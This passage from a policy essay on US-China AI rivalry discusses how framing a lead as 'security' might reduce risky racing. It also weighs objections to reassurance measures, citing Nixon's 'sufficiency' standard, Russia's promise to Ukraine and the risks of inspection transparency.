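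Many apparent losses would seem neutral if officials judged their position by the country's security instead of the size of its lead. In the earlier example, officials who wanted a ten-point lead over China preferred to rush out an untested system when the lead shrank to six. If they had asked only whether China's AI could defeat American defences, they might have seen no loss, and so no reason to gamble.

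But the new reference point could make a real setback more dangerous. A government that had calmly accepted a smaller lead might react strongly if it believed it was about to lose its security. Because framing has only a modest effect, the new reference point would matter mainly in close decisions and would not restrain a leader who had good reason to expect subjugation.

Richard Nixon tried something similar with nuclear weapons. He campaigned for president in 1968 on restoring American superiority, but in January 1969 he said "sufficiency" was a better term. His deputy defence secretary, David Packard, reportedly said the word was useful in speeches and otherwise meant nothing. The new standard helped Nixon justify an arms agreement with the Soviet Union in 1972, but within a few years the Committee on the Present Danger was campaigning against the loss of superiority. A security standard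 for AI would last longer only if it specified particular dangers, such as a rival's ability to disable American nuclear forces, and had support from both parties.

### Objections to reassurance

States have broken important promises before. In 1994 Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory, but it seized Crimea 20 years later. A Chinese leader could reasonably doubt an American promise that depended on every future president keeping it. Patell and Guest reply that the promise need not last forever, because a rival may expect to catch up eventually.

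Transparency can also help an attacker. An inspector who confirms that a data centre has no dangerous model may also learn where the centre is vulnerable or how its owner trains models. The danger is greatest for the weaker side, whose secrecy may be hiding how far behind it is. Mazarr's plan contains this tension, since it calls for openness about American intentions but for concealing parts of the AI infrastructure. Concealment makes sites harder to hit, but it also gives a rival more reason to attack on suspicion. Even an offer of reassurance can alarm a rival. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons might suggest that such weapons were on the way.

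Restraint might also encourage a rival to race harder or demand more. Patell and Guest accept that a rival could use the threat of war to extract unreasonable promises, so the promises they propose cover only other countries' survival. Under those promises, the United States could still compete, defend its allies and retaliate. The Soviet Union challenged the United States over Berlin and Cuba after Eisenhower had rejected preventive war, but it might have done so anyway.

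No government has tried escrow, automatic punishment or the full Rideout strategy for AI. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei that found that the political damage from breaking a promise can make reassurance credible. But they doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gained from it. The incident channel would be much easier to test, because the two governments could use it for drills and minor incidents before a serious crisis.
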